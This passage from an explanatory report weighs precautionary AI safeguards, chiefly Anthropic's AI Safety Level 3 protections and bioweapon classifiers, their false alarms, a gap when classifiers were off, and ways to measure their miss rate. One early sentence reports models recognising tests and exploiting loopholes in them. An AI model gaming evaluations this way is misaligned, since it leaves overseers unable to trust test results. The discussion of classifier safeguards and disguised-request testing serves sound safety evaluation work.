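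Measures that are easy to reverse and have an end date reduce the first risk, because they are less likely to become entrenched. The second risk depends on whether tests give a reliable sign before the harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A test that misses many dangerous models makes waiting riskier, as the weaker sign did in the worked example.

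Since the report came out in February 2026, the dilemma has eased for AI hacking but not for biological weapons. Testers had evidence within months that AI can break into computers, because they could let models attack simulated networks. Nobody can run an equivalent test to see whether amateurs with AI would succeed in making a biological weapon, so researchers have to rely on partial substitutes, such as how well a model answers questions about individual steps.

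### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4, its policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established whether Opus 4 was that capable, but applied the protections because it "could not rule out the need" for them.

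Anthropic tightened security to stop outsiders from stealing the model. It also added classifiers, which are separate AI programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Vetted researchers could apply for exemptions. The company expected some false positives, meaning blocks on legitimate work, and said it might return to the older protections if the new ones proved unnecessary.

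"Could not rule out" is a very low threshold, since tests can rarely prove that a model is harmless, but it was reasonable for a precaution this mild and reversible. The design used graded levels of protection, set the measures for each level in advance and allowed them to be reversed. However, it had no end date, and Anthropic gave no probability that the protections were needed.

Anthropic has since expanded the precaution, saying in September 2026 that it had added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research with possible military uses (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, 2026). False alarms had already become a problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks on that model by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.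 If all the blocks it removed were mistakes, at least about 85% of the original blocks were false alarms.

Anthropic also left a serious gap by having its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). This may have done little harm because contractors are easier to trace than anonymous customers, but the classifiers could not have stopped any misuse in those exchanges.

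Anthropic disclosed the gap in one of the regular risk reports it had introduced when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and it downgraded its own earlier assessment. This is a point in favour of routine reporting. The rewrite also addressed a weakness of graded levels. Anthropic admitted that the thresholds between levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

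In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, but it couldn't determine whether their research was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026). Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether its safeguards have prevented an attack. Independent biologists could review a random sample of blocked requests to estimate the false alarm ratio. Testers could estimate the miss rate by sending the models disguised dangerous requests and counting how many get through.
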